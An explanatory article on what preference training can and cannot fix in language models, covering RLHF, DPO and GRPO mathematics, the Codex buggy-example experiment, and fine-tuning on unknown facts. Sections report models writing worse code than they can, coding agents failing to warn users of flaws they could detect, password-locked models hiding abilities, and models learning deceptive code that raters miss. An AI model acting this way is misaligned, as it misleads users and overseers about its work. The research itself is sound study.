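# Which model failures preference feedback can fix and which need new capabilities

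## How preference training changes a model's answers

Preference training is a late stage of building a language model. People or other models compare answers and pick the better one, and an algorithm then makes the model more likely to give answers like the ones they picked. The best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), became famous with the release of ChatGPT in 2022.

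Developers often use preference training when a model gives wrong answers. The model may lack the fact, perception or skill that the question requires, or it may have what it needs and still answer wrongly. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) describes how the second kind of failure can arise. A model should learn about a misconception that half of all people hold, but nobody wants it to assert that misconception in half of its replies. Preference feedback can plausibly fix this kind of failure. Whether it can help a model that never learned the fact is a harder question, and much of the answer lies in the arithmetic of the training.

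### From raw text to an assistant

Given the text so far, a language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one), and drawing tokens one after another produces an answer. Pretraining sets those probabilities. The developer runs the model over trillions of tokens of web pages, books and code, and adjusts its weights, the billions of numbers inside it, so that it predicts each next token a little better. Pretraining usually takes most of the training computation. For DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model from 2025, it took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, compared with 147,000 for reinforcement learning, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025).

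A pretrained model continues text rather than answering questions. Lambert gives the base version of Llama 3.1 405B the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was". It correctly continues with George W. Bush, then runs on through the governor of Florida, an executive order and the calendar for 2009. Tülu 3 405B, a model with the later training stages, replies in two clean sentences. Both models had the fact, but the later training changed the text around it.

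Developers first change a model's answers through supervised fine-tuning. They collect prompts with good answers and train the model to predict those answers token by token. InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model whose training method became standard, used about 10,000 such examples.

Labelers then compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. A reward model, usually a copy of the language model with a new last layer that outputs a single number, is trained to give scores that fit the labelers' choices. The usual assumption, called the Bradley–Terry model, is that answer A beats answer B with probability σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1. If the scores are equal, each answer has a 50% chance of winning. If A scores 2 points higher, it wins about 88% of the time.

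Then the reinforcement learning begins. The model writes answers to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm (in InstructGPT it was proximal policy optimization, PPO) adjusts the weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. With no other constraint this goes wrong fairly quickly, because the model drifts toward whatever the reward model overrates. Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, point out that a perfect reward would not cure the problem: pure maximization ends with all the probability on the single top-scoring text. So developers subtract a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, meaning the model as it was before the feedback training. The quantity to maximize becomes

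average reward − β × KL(new model ‖ starting model)

KL, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Here it is the average of log(new probability / old probability) over answers that the new model writes, and it is zero when nothing has changed. The number β sets how strongly training penalizes this divergence. The smaller β is, the further the model can move from where it started to get a higher reward.

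Direct preference optimization (DPO), the method that Rafailov and colleagues introduced, aims at the same objective with far less machinery. It has no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning loop. For each pair, with w the preferred answer and l the rejected one, training lowers the loss

−log σ( β log(new(w)/old(w)) − β log(new(l)/old(l)) )

which raises w relative to l, with both measured against the starting model.

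In its original form, DPO trains on a fixed set of answer pairs, while PPO trains on-policy, meaning on answers the model has just produced. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* proves that the two approaches have the same optima under idealized assumptions, but on-policy training did better in its experiment. Two runs trained Pythia-1.4B, a small open model, to summarize posts, using the same starting model, human preference data, DPO loss and number of steps. One used the fixed pairs. The other drew 25 fresh answers per prompt from the model, ranked them with a reward model fitted to the same preferences, and trained on the top and bottom of the ranking. GPT-4o, acting as judge, preferred the fixed-pair model's summaries to human-written ones 49.7% of the time, and the on-policy model's 56.1% of the time. According to the paper, sampling from a model creates no new information, and passing preferences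 through a reward model can only lose information. The improvement therefore can't come from the fresh samples supplying new facts.

### Where the reward comes from

Lambert contrasts two requests. One is for a short poem about an optimistic goldfish, where only personal taste can decide between two attempts. The other asks who the president of the United States is, which can be checked against an answer key. A correctness reward is given for an answer that a key, a program or a judge model confirms is right, rather than for one that people like. In mathematics, the program compares final answers, and in coding it runs tests. The literature mostly calls training with these rewards reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), a name introduced with Tülu 3 in 2024.

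Raters may prefer a wrong answer because it is fluent and they cannot check it, and Lambert notes that preference data can put too much weight on sounding supportive or confident. So if a model still gets a fact wrong after RLHF, it may have been unable to learn the right answer, or the raters' preferences may not have favored that answer. Rewarding correctness directly removes most of this ambiguity, although a judge model or a poorly designed test can also accept wrong answers. Much of the best evidence about what feedback can fix therefore comes from correctness rewards rather than human preferences. If rewarding correct answers fails to produce them, rewarding answers that people like will presumably fail too.

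The results can carry over from one kind of reward to the other because the underlying problem is the same. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (Fan, 2026) uses the penalized objective above for both, changing only the source of the reward.

Much of the work with correctness rewards uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. PPO needs a second network, about as large as the model, to estimate an answer's expected score. GRPO instead compares a group of answers that the model writes to the same question (64 in *DeepSeekMath*). It subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides the result by the group's standard deviation. This adjusted score determines whether training makes the answer more or less likely. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes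 the version with the simplest reward, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. If one answer in ten is right, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3, so the right answer's adjusted score is +3 and each wrong answer's is about −0.33.

If all ten answers to a question are wrong, or all ten are right, every score equals the average and training on that question doesn't change the model. Lambert reports that many teams therefore sample the starting model before training and keep only the questions it solves between 20% and 80% of the time, which excludes those it never gets right.

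### The best possible result, worked out

The penalized objective has an exact solution, which Rafailov and colleagues state as follows (with the notation slightly simplified):

new(y | x) = old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) ÷ Z(x)

Here x is the question and y is one complete answer to it. The starting model gives that answer with probability old(y | x), and the model after ideal training gives it with probability new(y | x). The reward for the answer is r(x, y), β sets how strongly training penalizes drift from the starting model, and exp is the exponential function. Z(x) is the sum of old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) over every possible answer, and dividing by it makes the new probabilities add up to 1. Since Z(x) is the same for every answer to a question, each answer's new probability is proportional to old(y | x) × exp(r(x, y)/β).

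Training maximizes the average of r − β log(new/old) over the new model's answers. Dividing by −β makes this the same as minimizing the average of log(new/old) − r/β, which equals log(new / (old × exp(r/β))). Dividing the denominator by Z makes it a proper distribution, and the average becomes the KL divergence between the new model and the reweighted starting model, minus log Z, which training cannot change. A KL divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two distributions match, so the best new model is the reweighted starting model.

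Korbak and colleagues interpret this as Bayesian updating, with the starting model as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, describes it as tilting the starting model toward high reward rather than maximizing reward outright. In both interpretations, training multiplies each answer's old probability by a factor that depends on its reward. An answer with an old probability of zero therefore stays at zero whatever its reward, and one with a probability close to zero needs an enormous factor to become likely.

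In a hypothetical example, a right answer earns 1, "I don't know" earns 0.5, a wrong answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The starting model answers one question correctly 10% of the time and a second question correctly one time in a million. It says "I don't know" to each 5% of the time.

| Answer | Reward | Multiplier exp(r/β) | 10% question: before | 10% question: after | One-in-a-million question: before | One-in-a-million question: after |
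|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 1 | 22,026 | 10% | 99.6% | 0.0001% | 0.3% |
| "I don't know" | 0.5 | 148 | 5% | 0.3% | 5% | 88% |
| Wrong | 0 | 1 | 85% | 0.04% | 95% | 11% |

Both questions use the same rewards and the same β. Training almost completely fixes the error on the question where the right answer starts at a probability of 10%. On the question where it starts at one in a million, training teaches the model to abstain (decline to answer). The right answer becomes about 2,600 times more likely, but that raises its probability to only about 0.26%. Abstention starts at 5%, so a modest multiplier is enough to make it the most likely response.

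Judged only by wrong answers, the model improves greatly on both questions, with errors falling from 85% to almost nothing on one and from 95% to 11% on the other. On the one-in-a-million question, this drop is suppression, meaning that the model makes fewer errors because it abstains more often, not because it gets more right. With these rewards, the right answer ends up more likely than abstention only if its probability before training was above about one in 3,000. This threshold depends on the reward for abstaining, and choosing that reward is a separate problem.

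The result also depends strongly on β. Halving β to 0.05 changes the ideal result for the one-in-a-million question to 31% right and 69% abstention. The effective β can also be lower than the stated one. Some teams periodically replace the reference model in the penalty with the latest version of the model in training, as *DeepSeekMath* does in its iterative variant. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) proves that k rounds of this have the same optimum as a single round with β divided by k. Three rounds at 0.1 would thus raise the one-in-a-million answer to about 98%. Lambert lists several reasoning models whose developers dropped the penalty altogether. In theory, then, enough training can make any answer likely if its initial probability is above zero.

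### Where real training departs from the formula

The sum in the formula runs over every possible answer, but on-policy training acts only on answers the model writes. If the model samples answers in groups of 64, an answer with a 10% chance appears at least once in 99.9% of groups, while a one-in-a-million answer appears in roughly one group out of 15,600. Training can't reward that answer until the model writes it, and a smaller β does not help.

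Abstention doesn't have this problem. A model that abstains 5% of the time does so about three times in 64 answers, and an abstention scores highest in any group with no right answer. In a GRPO group with one "I don't know" and nineteen wrong answers, the abstention gets an advantage of about +4.4 and each wrong answer gets −0.2. As the model abstains more often, it makes fewer attempts and lucky correct answers become even rarer, so the 0.3% in the table is probably optimistic.

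Korbak and colleagues distinguish two ways training can fail. The target distribution can be wrong, or training can fail to reach it. Both failures can affect the one-in-a-million question. Fan also notes that the formula describes the target, which practical algorithms may not reach.

*RL's Razor*, a 2026 study by Shenfeld and colleagues that Lambert summarizes, found that even without a KL penalty, on-policy training tends to reach solutions close to the starting model, because each update works on answers to which the model already gives some probability. *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025), a theoretical study with small experiments, found that output diversity declined continuously during training without the penalty. Adding the penalty preserved some diversity but lowered training accuracy, and it could limit how much an initially weak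 model improved.

The formula also treats each question separately, as if the model kept a different table of answers for each one. A real network uses the same weights for every question, so a training step that makes one answer more likely also shifts the answers to other questions, including questions outside the training set. Unlike the limits described so far, this can make feedback either more or less effective than the formula suggests. *DeepSeekMath*'s reinforcement learning used only questions related to two English benchmarks, but accuracy on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark, rose from 84.6% to 88.8%.

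The spillover can also make a model worse, particularly when it trains on fixed answers. Lambert describes an experiment by Chu and colleagues (2025) in which models learned to navigate city streets with directions such as "north" and were then tested with "left" and "right". Reinforcement learning raised per-step accuracy on this test from 80.8% to 91.8%, while supervised fine-tuning, which trains on fixed answers, lowered it to 1.3%.

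The odds of a right answer to the one-in-a-million question can therefore improve. If training on easier problems strengthens a method that the hard problem also needs, the right answer may become common enough to sample, and the reward can then reinforce it directly. This is easy to imagine for algebra but much harder for the birthplace of an obscure painter. Practice on other painters can't teach the model a town it never learned, though it might help the model retrieve one that is already in its weights.

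Researchers disagree about whether post-training can give a model abilities that its base model lacks. In the talk *An introduction to reinforcement learning from human feedback and post-training*, Lambert (2026) writes on one slide, "Base models determine the ceiling. Post-training's job has been to reach it." On a later slide, he leaves open whether large-scale reinforcement learning teaches new abilities or only draws out those the base model already has. In his book, he applies the ceiling view only to lighter training recipes.

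### Looking for what a model does not say

On this account, it is important to know how likely the model is to answer correctly before preference training. A single reply provides very little evidence of this, because a model that is right 10% of the time and one that is right one time in a million will both usually be wrong.

Sampling a model repeatedly can distinguish questions it sometimes answers correctly from those it almost never does. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is right. If each sample is right with probability p, the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^k. With 64 samples, that chance is 99.9% for a question the model answers correctly 10% of the time, and 0.006% for one it answers correctly one time in a million. Sampling has practical limits, since an even chance of seeing the one-in-a-million answer would take about 700,000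 attempts.

A probe is a small classifier that tests whether a model's internal state contains a particular piece of information. The internal state is the long list of numbers that each layer produces as the model processes an input. Researchers record these numbers for many inputs where they know the truth, such as whether a statement is correct or whether an image contains a dog. They then train the classifier to predict the truth from the numbers and test it on new inputs. If it does well, the information is encoded, meaning it is present in the model whether or not it reaches the output. A probe can succeed on questions where thousands of sampled answers are all wrong, but it may also pick up patterns the model doesn't use to produce its answers.

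## Inability or misalignment: the Codex test with buggy code

Sampling and probing can find a correct answer that a model rarely or never gives by default. Whether the model counts as able to give that answer depends on what "able" means. In 2021, OpenAI researchers proposed a working definition and reported an experiment in which a coding model wrote worse programs than it could have.

*Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) introduced Codex, a GPT language model that OpenAI trained further on public code from GitHub. Its descendants powered the coding assistant GitHub Copilot. Codex had learned to predict the next token and had no preference training, so the researchers expected it to follow confused code with more confused code, even if it could write better code.

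### The same problems after good and bad examples

The test used HumanEval, a set of short Python problems that the researchers wrote by hand. Each problem has a description of what a function should do and unit tests, which are small programs that check the function's output. For 30 of the problems, the researchers wrote a solution with one subtle bug, such as an off-by-one error or a single mistyped character. Code like this often runs without raising an error but gives a wrong answer.

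Codex then attempted 158 problems. Before each one, the prompt showed three other problems with correct solutions, three with buggy solutions, or no examples. The researchers drew the examples at random from the set of 30. In some prompts, they also included a comment in which they told Codex to write correct code even if the previous code had bugs.

Codex wrote worse code after buggy examples than after correct ones, and the gap grew with model size. The added instruction helped only a little. Even with no examples, Codex did significantly worse than after correct ones.

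Inability is a poor explanation for this. Each comparison used the same model, problems and tests, and the correct examples solved other problems, so they did not give the answer away. Lack of skill should also matter less in larger models. Codex solved 13.2% of HumanEval problems on the first try with 300 million parameters and 28.8% with 12 billion, yet buggy examples lowered the larger models' scores more. Part of that trend is arithmetic, since a model that solves 2% of problems can lose at most 2 percentage points. Rohin Shah (2021), summarizing the paper in the *Alignment Newsletter*, suggested that the loss also grows because larger models are better at picking up the correlation between past bugs and future ones.

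The buggy examples might also have been so unusual that they confused the model. Chen and colleagues thought this unlikely to matter much, because GitHub is full of poor code and their bugs were of common kinds. *Overthinking the Truth* (Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt, 2023) provides better evidence against this explanation. In its experiments, language models were given text-classification examples with systematically swapped labels. GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, increasingly chose the particular wrong label that the examples indicated, whereas a confused model would have made errors at random.

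Halawi and colleagues also switched off all of GPT-J's layers after the sixteenth. This raised its average accuracy after wrong examples from 37.4% to 47.7%, so the late layers were overriding a better answer. The full model scored 65.5% after correct examples, so the intervention recovered a little over a third of the gap. The rest may not be misalignment, because the model also learns what the task is from correct labels, whereas in the Codex test it could already learn this from the problem description.

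Other experiments with bugs are harder to interpret. Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, put the bug inside the unfinished program, for example by changing a plus to a minus. The pass rate of CodeGen-2B, an open coding model, fell from 54.9% to 3.1%. But a correct continuation had to work around the flaw, which can be difficult or even impossible. With no partial code, the model passed 9.3% of the time, which is roughly what it could have achieved by ignoring the flawed start. Only the difference between 3.1% and 9.3% is good evidence of unused ability.

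*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models complete lines of code that programmers had once gotten wrong, compared with ordinary lines. GPT-4 completed 12.27% of the bug-prone lines correctly and 29.85% of the ordinary ones. The two sets contain different lines here, so the bug-prone ones may just be harder. Still, 44.44% of the bugs the models produced were identical to the historical ones, which suggests that the models had learned some of the buggy versions from their training data.

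### What counts as misalignment

A common informal definition of an aligned model is one that intends to do what the user wants. Chen and colleagues found it unclear how to apply this to a language model, whose intentions, if it has any, nobody can observe. They replaced intention with two abilities that an experiment can test. A model is misaligned if it outputs B in a case where the user would prefer A, and it is both

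- capable of outputting A instead, and
- capable of distinguishing situations where the user wants A from situations where the user wants B.

Without the second condition, a model that can write both formal and casual letters would count as misaligned whenever it guessed the wrong style from an ambiguous request.

"Capable" includes latent ability. According to the paper, either of two findings is enough to establish it:

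- Someone can get the model to do the task through prompting, direct changes to its internals, fine-tuning on far less data than pretraining used, or another technique that draws out existing abilities rather than adding new ones.
- The model can do some other task that is known to require this one.

Codex's results after correct examples showed that it could write better code. The evidence for the other half of the definition was weaker. Chen and colleagues assumed, without testing it, that a little fine-tuning would let Codex detect an instruction to write correct code.

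A newer experiment addresses that weakness. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, took real C and C++ projects and removed a section of code where a memory-safety flaw had once occurred. Coding agents, models that can explore and edit a project by themselves, had to write the missing code. Each project had two versions, one in which similar code elsewhere included the necessary safety check and one in which it did not. Across five agents, the share of secure solutions was on average 35.4 percentage points lower in the version without the check. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, it fell from 91% to 42%.

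The researchers then asked three of the agents whether the flawed code they had just written contained any bugs. On average, the agents identified the exact flaw 69.9% of the time. This shows that they could usually tell flawed code from sound code, and few users want a memory flaw. They may not have noticed the flaw while writing, though, because the question prompted them to look for bugs. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found the flaw in 75.8% of these reviews, but none of its original closing messages had warned the user about it.

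### Objections to the definition

Beth Barnes (2021), who co-wrote the Codex paper, repeated the definition in an Alignment Forum post calling for more such experiments. Readers questioned details of the definition in the comments.

One commenter pointed out that users prefer working code to buggy code if all else is equal, but may also want the code to be short, clear and elegant. A model that fails on one of these qualities may still be making the best tradeoff it can. To show misalignment, a researcher would have to show that the model could have done better overall and understood how the user weighs these qualities. Barnes agreed that the definition contains a hidden "all else being equal", but didn't expect this to change many conclusions at the time. Ideally, A would be the best answer according to the user and B would be every worse answer, but Barnes thought narrower categories were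 simpler to analyze.

The commenter expected the Codex result to hold despite this objection, and it probably does, since an off-by-one error doesn't make code shorter or clearer. The objection is stronger against the experiment by Sun and colleagues, because developers often want new code to match the old. When the researchers told the agents to follow the project's style, the gap widened, reaching 55 points for GPT-5.6 Sol. But a gap remained when they asked for good security practice and gave no instruction about style. Sol's solutions were then secure 100% of the time in the secure projects and 68% in the insecure ones.

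The commenter also objected to inferring one ability from another, such as concluding that a model that can add three-digit numbers can add single digits. The commenter argued that nobody can know this from the outside, because the network may compute something that implies the single-digit sums without ever producing them separately, and may have no way to extract them. Barnes accepted that the inference needs assumptions about the model's internals, but hoped that such implicit knowledge was close enough to count, since the model might work out the missing piece if it thought about the topic or learned a small amount more. Barnes was concerned with whether a model could use such knowledge to outsmart people. This reasoning is less reassuring for predicting what feedback can repair, because separating out the missing piece may itself take a lot of training.

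The commenter also suspected that if no prompt or fine-tuning can get a model to do something, the model can't do it. Barnes thought there could be exceptions, because the part of a model that solves a problem might be connected to the part that makes plans but not to the part that produces output, much as people act on subconscious knowledge they can't put into words. The commenter replied that failing to bring out an ability is still some evidence that the model lacks it, and that doing arithmetic internally is not the same as being able to output the result.

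*Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs* (Du and Hu, 2026) reports a disconnect somewhat like the one Barnes described. Models often answer when asked for the cotangent of −540°, which is undefined. Yet in models with 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, a single direction in the internal state separated impossible math and code questions from answerable ones before the model wrote anything. This direction was nearly perpendicular to the one that controls refusals of harmful requests. Du and Hu conclude that the models detect the impossibility, but that this signal doesn't reach the mechanism for refusing.

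A reader of Shah's summary objected to the word "misalignment" because Codex was trained to find the most probable continuation, which after buggy code is often more buggy code. Shah replied that what matters is whether the model solves the user's problem, not what its developers trained it to do. The reader's point is encouraging for preference training, because if one training objective made the bugs likely, a different one could plausibly make correct code likely. Chen and colleagues suggested RLHF as a possible remedy, with automated tests to help human labelers judge the code. The 2026 results suggest that general post-training does not fix the problem automatically, and Sun and colleagues recommend training on many tasks where the existing code is vulnerable.

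### How much help is allowed

Barnes admitted to having no precise rule for when fine-tuning is light enough to reveal an ability rather than add one. The distinction matters for Codex. GPT-3 solved none of the HumanEval problems. After training on 100 billion tokens, mostly code, the 12-billion-parameter Codex solved 28.8% on the first try and about 70% when given 100 attempts at each. Starting from a pretrained language model gave no better final results than training from scratch, so it would be odd to say that the training only revealed an ability GPT-3 already had.

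The researchers then trained Codex on fewer than 10 billion additional tokens of correct standalone functions, the kind of code HumanEval tests. First-try success rose to 37.7%. That looks more like elicitation, which means getting a model to show an ability it already has. But the model may also have learned some new programming, and the score alone isn't enough to determine how much each contributed.

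Preference training can elicit coding ability in the same way. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022), RLHF without code data improved the HumanEval scores of large code models. A prompt of sample conversations with a helpful assistant, including a couple of coding examples, improved them more. Since that prompt changed no weights, the models must have had much of the ability before RLHF.

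Researchers also use different definitions of when a model has an ability. *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) calls an ability latent if prompting or steering (adjusting the model's internal states as it runs) can bring it out, and absent if it requires explicit training. An ability that appears only after light fine-tuning is therefore absent under this definition but present under the Codex paper's. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) makes the dependence on the amount of training explicit by measuring the performance a model can reach within a stated training budget. It trains with random rewards, which cannot teach the model the answers because they carry no information about which answers are correct.

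Another approach is to measure how much a model learns on the way to a better score. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, start from the observation that a latent ability and a missing one can produce the same score before training. Their measure adds up, over the training examples,

loss on the example before training on it − average loss of the final model on new examples

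The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives the right answer. With logarithms to base 2, an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 has a loss of 10 bits. Suppose a model starts there and ends up almost certain of the right answers. If it switches after five examples, at 10 bits each, it has absorbed about 50 bits. If it needs 10,000 examples, with an average loss of 5 bits each, it has absorbed about 50,000. The smaller total suggests elicitation and the larger one suggests teaching, although any cutoff between them would be a judgment call. The measure counts only what carries over to new examples, so it suits skills better than lists of unrelated facts.

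In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024), Greenblatt and Roger tested models with deliberately hidden abilities and found that a little training can reveal a great deal of what was hidden. Calling a model "capable" therefore means little unless we also say how many samples, what prompts and how much training it took.

### Four kinds of failure

For predicting the effect of feedback, a simple split between inability and misalignment is too coarse. It helps to separate four kinds of failure.

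| Failure | What is going on | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Not encoded | The knowledge, perception or skill is nowhere in the model | The birthplace of a painter who never appeared in the training data |
| Encoded but hard to reach | The information is in the model, but ordinary prompts and a realistic number of samples almost never bring it out | An internal signal that a question is impossible, which doesn't lead to a refusal |
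| Reachable but not preferred | The right answer appears in some samples, but the model favors another | Codex's extra bugs after buggy examples |
| Wrong in a way the rater cannot see | The rater cannot tell the wrong answer from a right one, or likes it better | Code that looks fine on careful inspection but does something harmful |

Finding out whether a fact is missing from a model or stored but hard to elicit requires a separate test of what the model has stored. Whether a correct answer counts as reachable depends on how many samples are drawn. Codex solves one of the HumanEval problems in the paper only once in 200 attempts. Someone using it as a coding assistant would almost never see it solve that problem, but about 27% of groups of 64 samples would contain a correct answer for reinforcement learning to reward.

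Errors that raters miss can overlap with any of the other failures. Preference training may then strengthen a wrong answer even when the model could easily produce the right one. Chen and colleagues warned that a highly capable model trained on user approval might learn to write the kind of deceptive code shown in the table. They considered alignment an open research problem for tasks that human labelers find hard to judge.

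## Teaching a model facts it never learned

A developer can try to teach a model a missing fact by adding training examples that state it. *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (Gekhman, Yona and colleagues, 2024) tested how well this works with supervised fine-tuning, which shows the model the full correct answer. The experiments used PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model that had only been pretrained, and EntityQuestions, a set of short factual questions about people, places and works.

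The researchers first tested which questions the model could already answer. They prompted it with each question ten times, using a different set of four solved examples each time. For each prompt, they collected one greedy answer, generated by always choosing the most probable next token, and 16 randomly sampled answers. They used the resulting 170 answers per question to sort the questions into four categories.

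| Category | Result | Share of questions | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Every greedy answer is right | 24% | Who founded Science of Mind? (Ernest Holmes) |
| Maybe known | Some greedy answers are right | 23% | What is the capital of Toledo District? (Punta Gorda) |
| Weakly known | Only random samples are ever right | 17% | What kind of work does Scott McGrew do? (Journalist) |
| Unknown | No answer is right | 36% | Where is Benedict located? (Hubbard County) |

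Getting 170 wrong answers doesn't prove that a model lacks a fact. If each of the 160 randomly sampled answers among them had a 1 in 1,000 chance of being right, all 160 would still be wrong about 85% of the time. But after fine-tuning on other questions, PaLM 2-S never got more than 3.2% of the unknown test questions right, so the "unknown" label seems to have been mostly accurate for that model.

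Li, Fu and colleagues found more exceptions in *Gradual Learning* (2024). They trained two open models only on "maybe known" facts and then sorted all the facts again. About 3% of the unknown facts in Qwen2-7B and about 8% in LLaMA3-8B had moved up to "maybe known" or "highly known". Some of these changes were due to chance, since facts also change category when only the sampling differs. Others may involve facts that the models had stored but could not recall.

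### New facts come slowly and damage old ones

Gekhman and colleagues then built training sets of 6,142 questions each and varied the share of unknown facts. They trained for 50 passes through the data, long enough for the model to reproduce every training answer. The test questions were about other people and places, so the model could only answer them from what it already knew. About a third of them covered facts the model didn't know, which is one reason the best overall score was only 43.6%.

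The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the known ones. Test accuracy usually peaked after five to ten passes through the training set, when the model had learned most of the known examples and only a small fraction of the unknown ones. Up to that point the unknown examples did no harm, and removing them from the training set made almost no difference to accuracy.

The damage came later, as the model learned the rest. With a training set that was half unknown, test accuracy fell from 43.0% at its peak to 38.8% after 50 passes. Across all the training sets, a simple linear formula fit the results well (R² = 0.86):

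test accuracy (%) ≈ 36.9 + 7.3 × (known examples learned ÷ all examples) − 8.3 × (unknown examples learned ÷ all examples)

For the half-unknown set, the last term predicts a loss of about 4.2 percentage points once the model has learned every unknown example, and the researchers observed the same drop.

After 50 passes on unknown facts alone, the model had lost facts it once knew very well. Its accuracy on "highly known" test questions was 55.8%, down from 95.6% at the best checkpoint. After 50 passes on "maybe known" facts, its accuracy on the same questions was still 97.5%, so long training alone did not cause the loss. Training on "maybe known" facts also gave the best overall score, because it improved the model's recall of other facts that it recalled only some of the time.

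The harm spread to kinds of questions that were not in the training data. For example, training a model on the locations of unfamiliar places could make it worse at naming the founders of companies. Accuracy fell by up to 6 points on these other kinds of questions, and by up to 14 on the kinds in the training data. Gekhman and colleagues took this as a sign that the model was learning a general behavior of giving answers not based on its existing knowledge.

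### Where the wrong answers come from

Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2025) studied what a model says when it doesn't know the answer in *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*. They argue that a model struggles to learn the separate answer to each unfamiliar training question, but easily learns one blind guess that does fairly well on all of them. It then gives the same guess when it meets other unfamiliar questions.

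Researchers fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on multiple-choice questions. In one training set, the answers to the unfamiliar questions were spread evenly over A, B, C and D. In another, half were B and half were C. The less familiar a test question was, the closer the model trained on the B-and-C set came to a 50–50 split between B and C, whatever the right answer was.

The same thing happened in reinforcement learning with a correctness reward. A right answer earned 2 points and a wrong one lost 3. When abstaining also lost 3 points, the model increasingly guessed on unfamiliar questions, since a random guess among four options loses only 1.75 points on average. When abstaining lost no points, it increasingly abstained. Both rewards changed how the model responded when it didn't know the answer, but neither taught it the answer.

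Kang and colleagues found similar behavior in reward models trained to judge whether answers were correct. If all the unfamiliar answers in training were correct, the reward model gave high scores to unfamiliar answers in general, including wrong ones. If those training answers were all wrong, it gave low scores even to unfamiliar answers that were correct. This is a problem for preference training because the reward model is usually a copy of the language model and tends to lack the same facts.

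Blind guessing explains a model's errors on questions it could never answer, but not why it forgets answers it used to give. In *How do language models learn facts?*, Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025) trained a small model (44 million parameters) from scratch on biographies of invented people, then fine-tuned it on biographies of new invented people. Within a few hundred steps, the model's knowledge of the original people collapsed, before it had learned much about the new ones. Mixing old biographies into the new data helped the model recover but did not prevent the initial collapse.

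The researchers traced the loss to the feed-forward layers, which work roughly like a lookup table from names to facts. The attention layers, which select the relevant words in the text, hardly changed. A toy network with no attention layers showed the same pattern of forgetting.

PaLM 2-S lost most of its accuracy later, as it learned the new facts. The other experiment's small model and artificial data may explain the difference, but both experiments suggest that new facts overwrite old ones.

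### Interference between similar facts

In April 2026, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues published a more specific explanation in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*. They first reproduced the original effect in newer models. They trained Qwen 2.5-1.5B on 8,000 facts it could already recall reliably and 8,000 it had not learned. It eventually learned about 95% of the new facts. Meanwhile, its accuracy on other facts it could reliably recall before the training peaked at 93% and then fell to 78%. When they left out the new facts, that accuracy stayed at about 96%.

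The researchers considered three possible causes: the model might be learning a habit of answering questions about facts it hasn't learned, it might be running out of capacity, or the new facts might be interfering with similar old ones. To separate these, they made up places and taught the model which country each one was in. Some places had realistic names, such as "Bergadena" (from Bergamo and Pasadena), and others had random identifiers, such as "Loc_fcfb46ee".

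The model learned both kinds of facts completely. A million facts about realistic names lowered its accuracy on real places by 39 points, but facts about random identifiers never lowered it by more than 4 points, even with a million facts. If the cause were a shortage of capacity or a general habit of guessing, the damage should have been similar in both cases.

Kaplan and colleagues also made names that were partly realistic and partly random. With 10,000 facts of each kind, forgetting rose with similarity to real city names:

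| Invented places | Similarity to real cities inside the model before training (cosine) | Loss of accuracy on real places |
|---|---|---|
| Random identifiers | 0.45 | 2.1 points |
| Names with two random pieces | 0.58 | 3.8 points |
| Names with one random piece | 0.64 | 7.2 points |
| Realistic names | 0.71 | 10.3 points |

A habit of guessing only about things that look like place names could produce a similar gradient, so this experiment alone doesn't rule out every explanation based on guessing. But the model's internal states for real places also shifted about twice as much when it learned realistic names as when it learned random identifiers, which is what interference would cause.

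A simple model of memory shows why similarity matters. Suppose the network represents each place as a list of numbers, called its key, and uses the key to look up a country. Teaching it that Bergadena is in Greece changes the lookup for every key that overlaps with Bergadena's. To a first approximation, the change in the score of any country for Milan is

(how much the training step favors that country) × (overlap between the keys for Bergadena and Milan)

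If enough of these changes add up, the model answers "Greece" instead of "Italy" for Milan. A random identifier produces an equally large change toward "Greece", but its key overlaps little with Milan's, so it has little effect on the answer for Milan.

The group reduced the damage with self-distillation, in which a model learns from an earlier copy of itself. They first trained the model for one pass on known facts to teach it the question format, then froze a copy. Next they trained the model on known and unknown facts together, with a penalty for moving its token probabilities away from the copy's. This resembles the KL penalty in preference training. Accuracy on old facts fell by about 2 points instead of 15, and the model learned almost as many new facts. A penalty on changes to the weights reduced forgetting only by interfering with learning the new facts.

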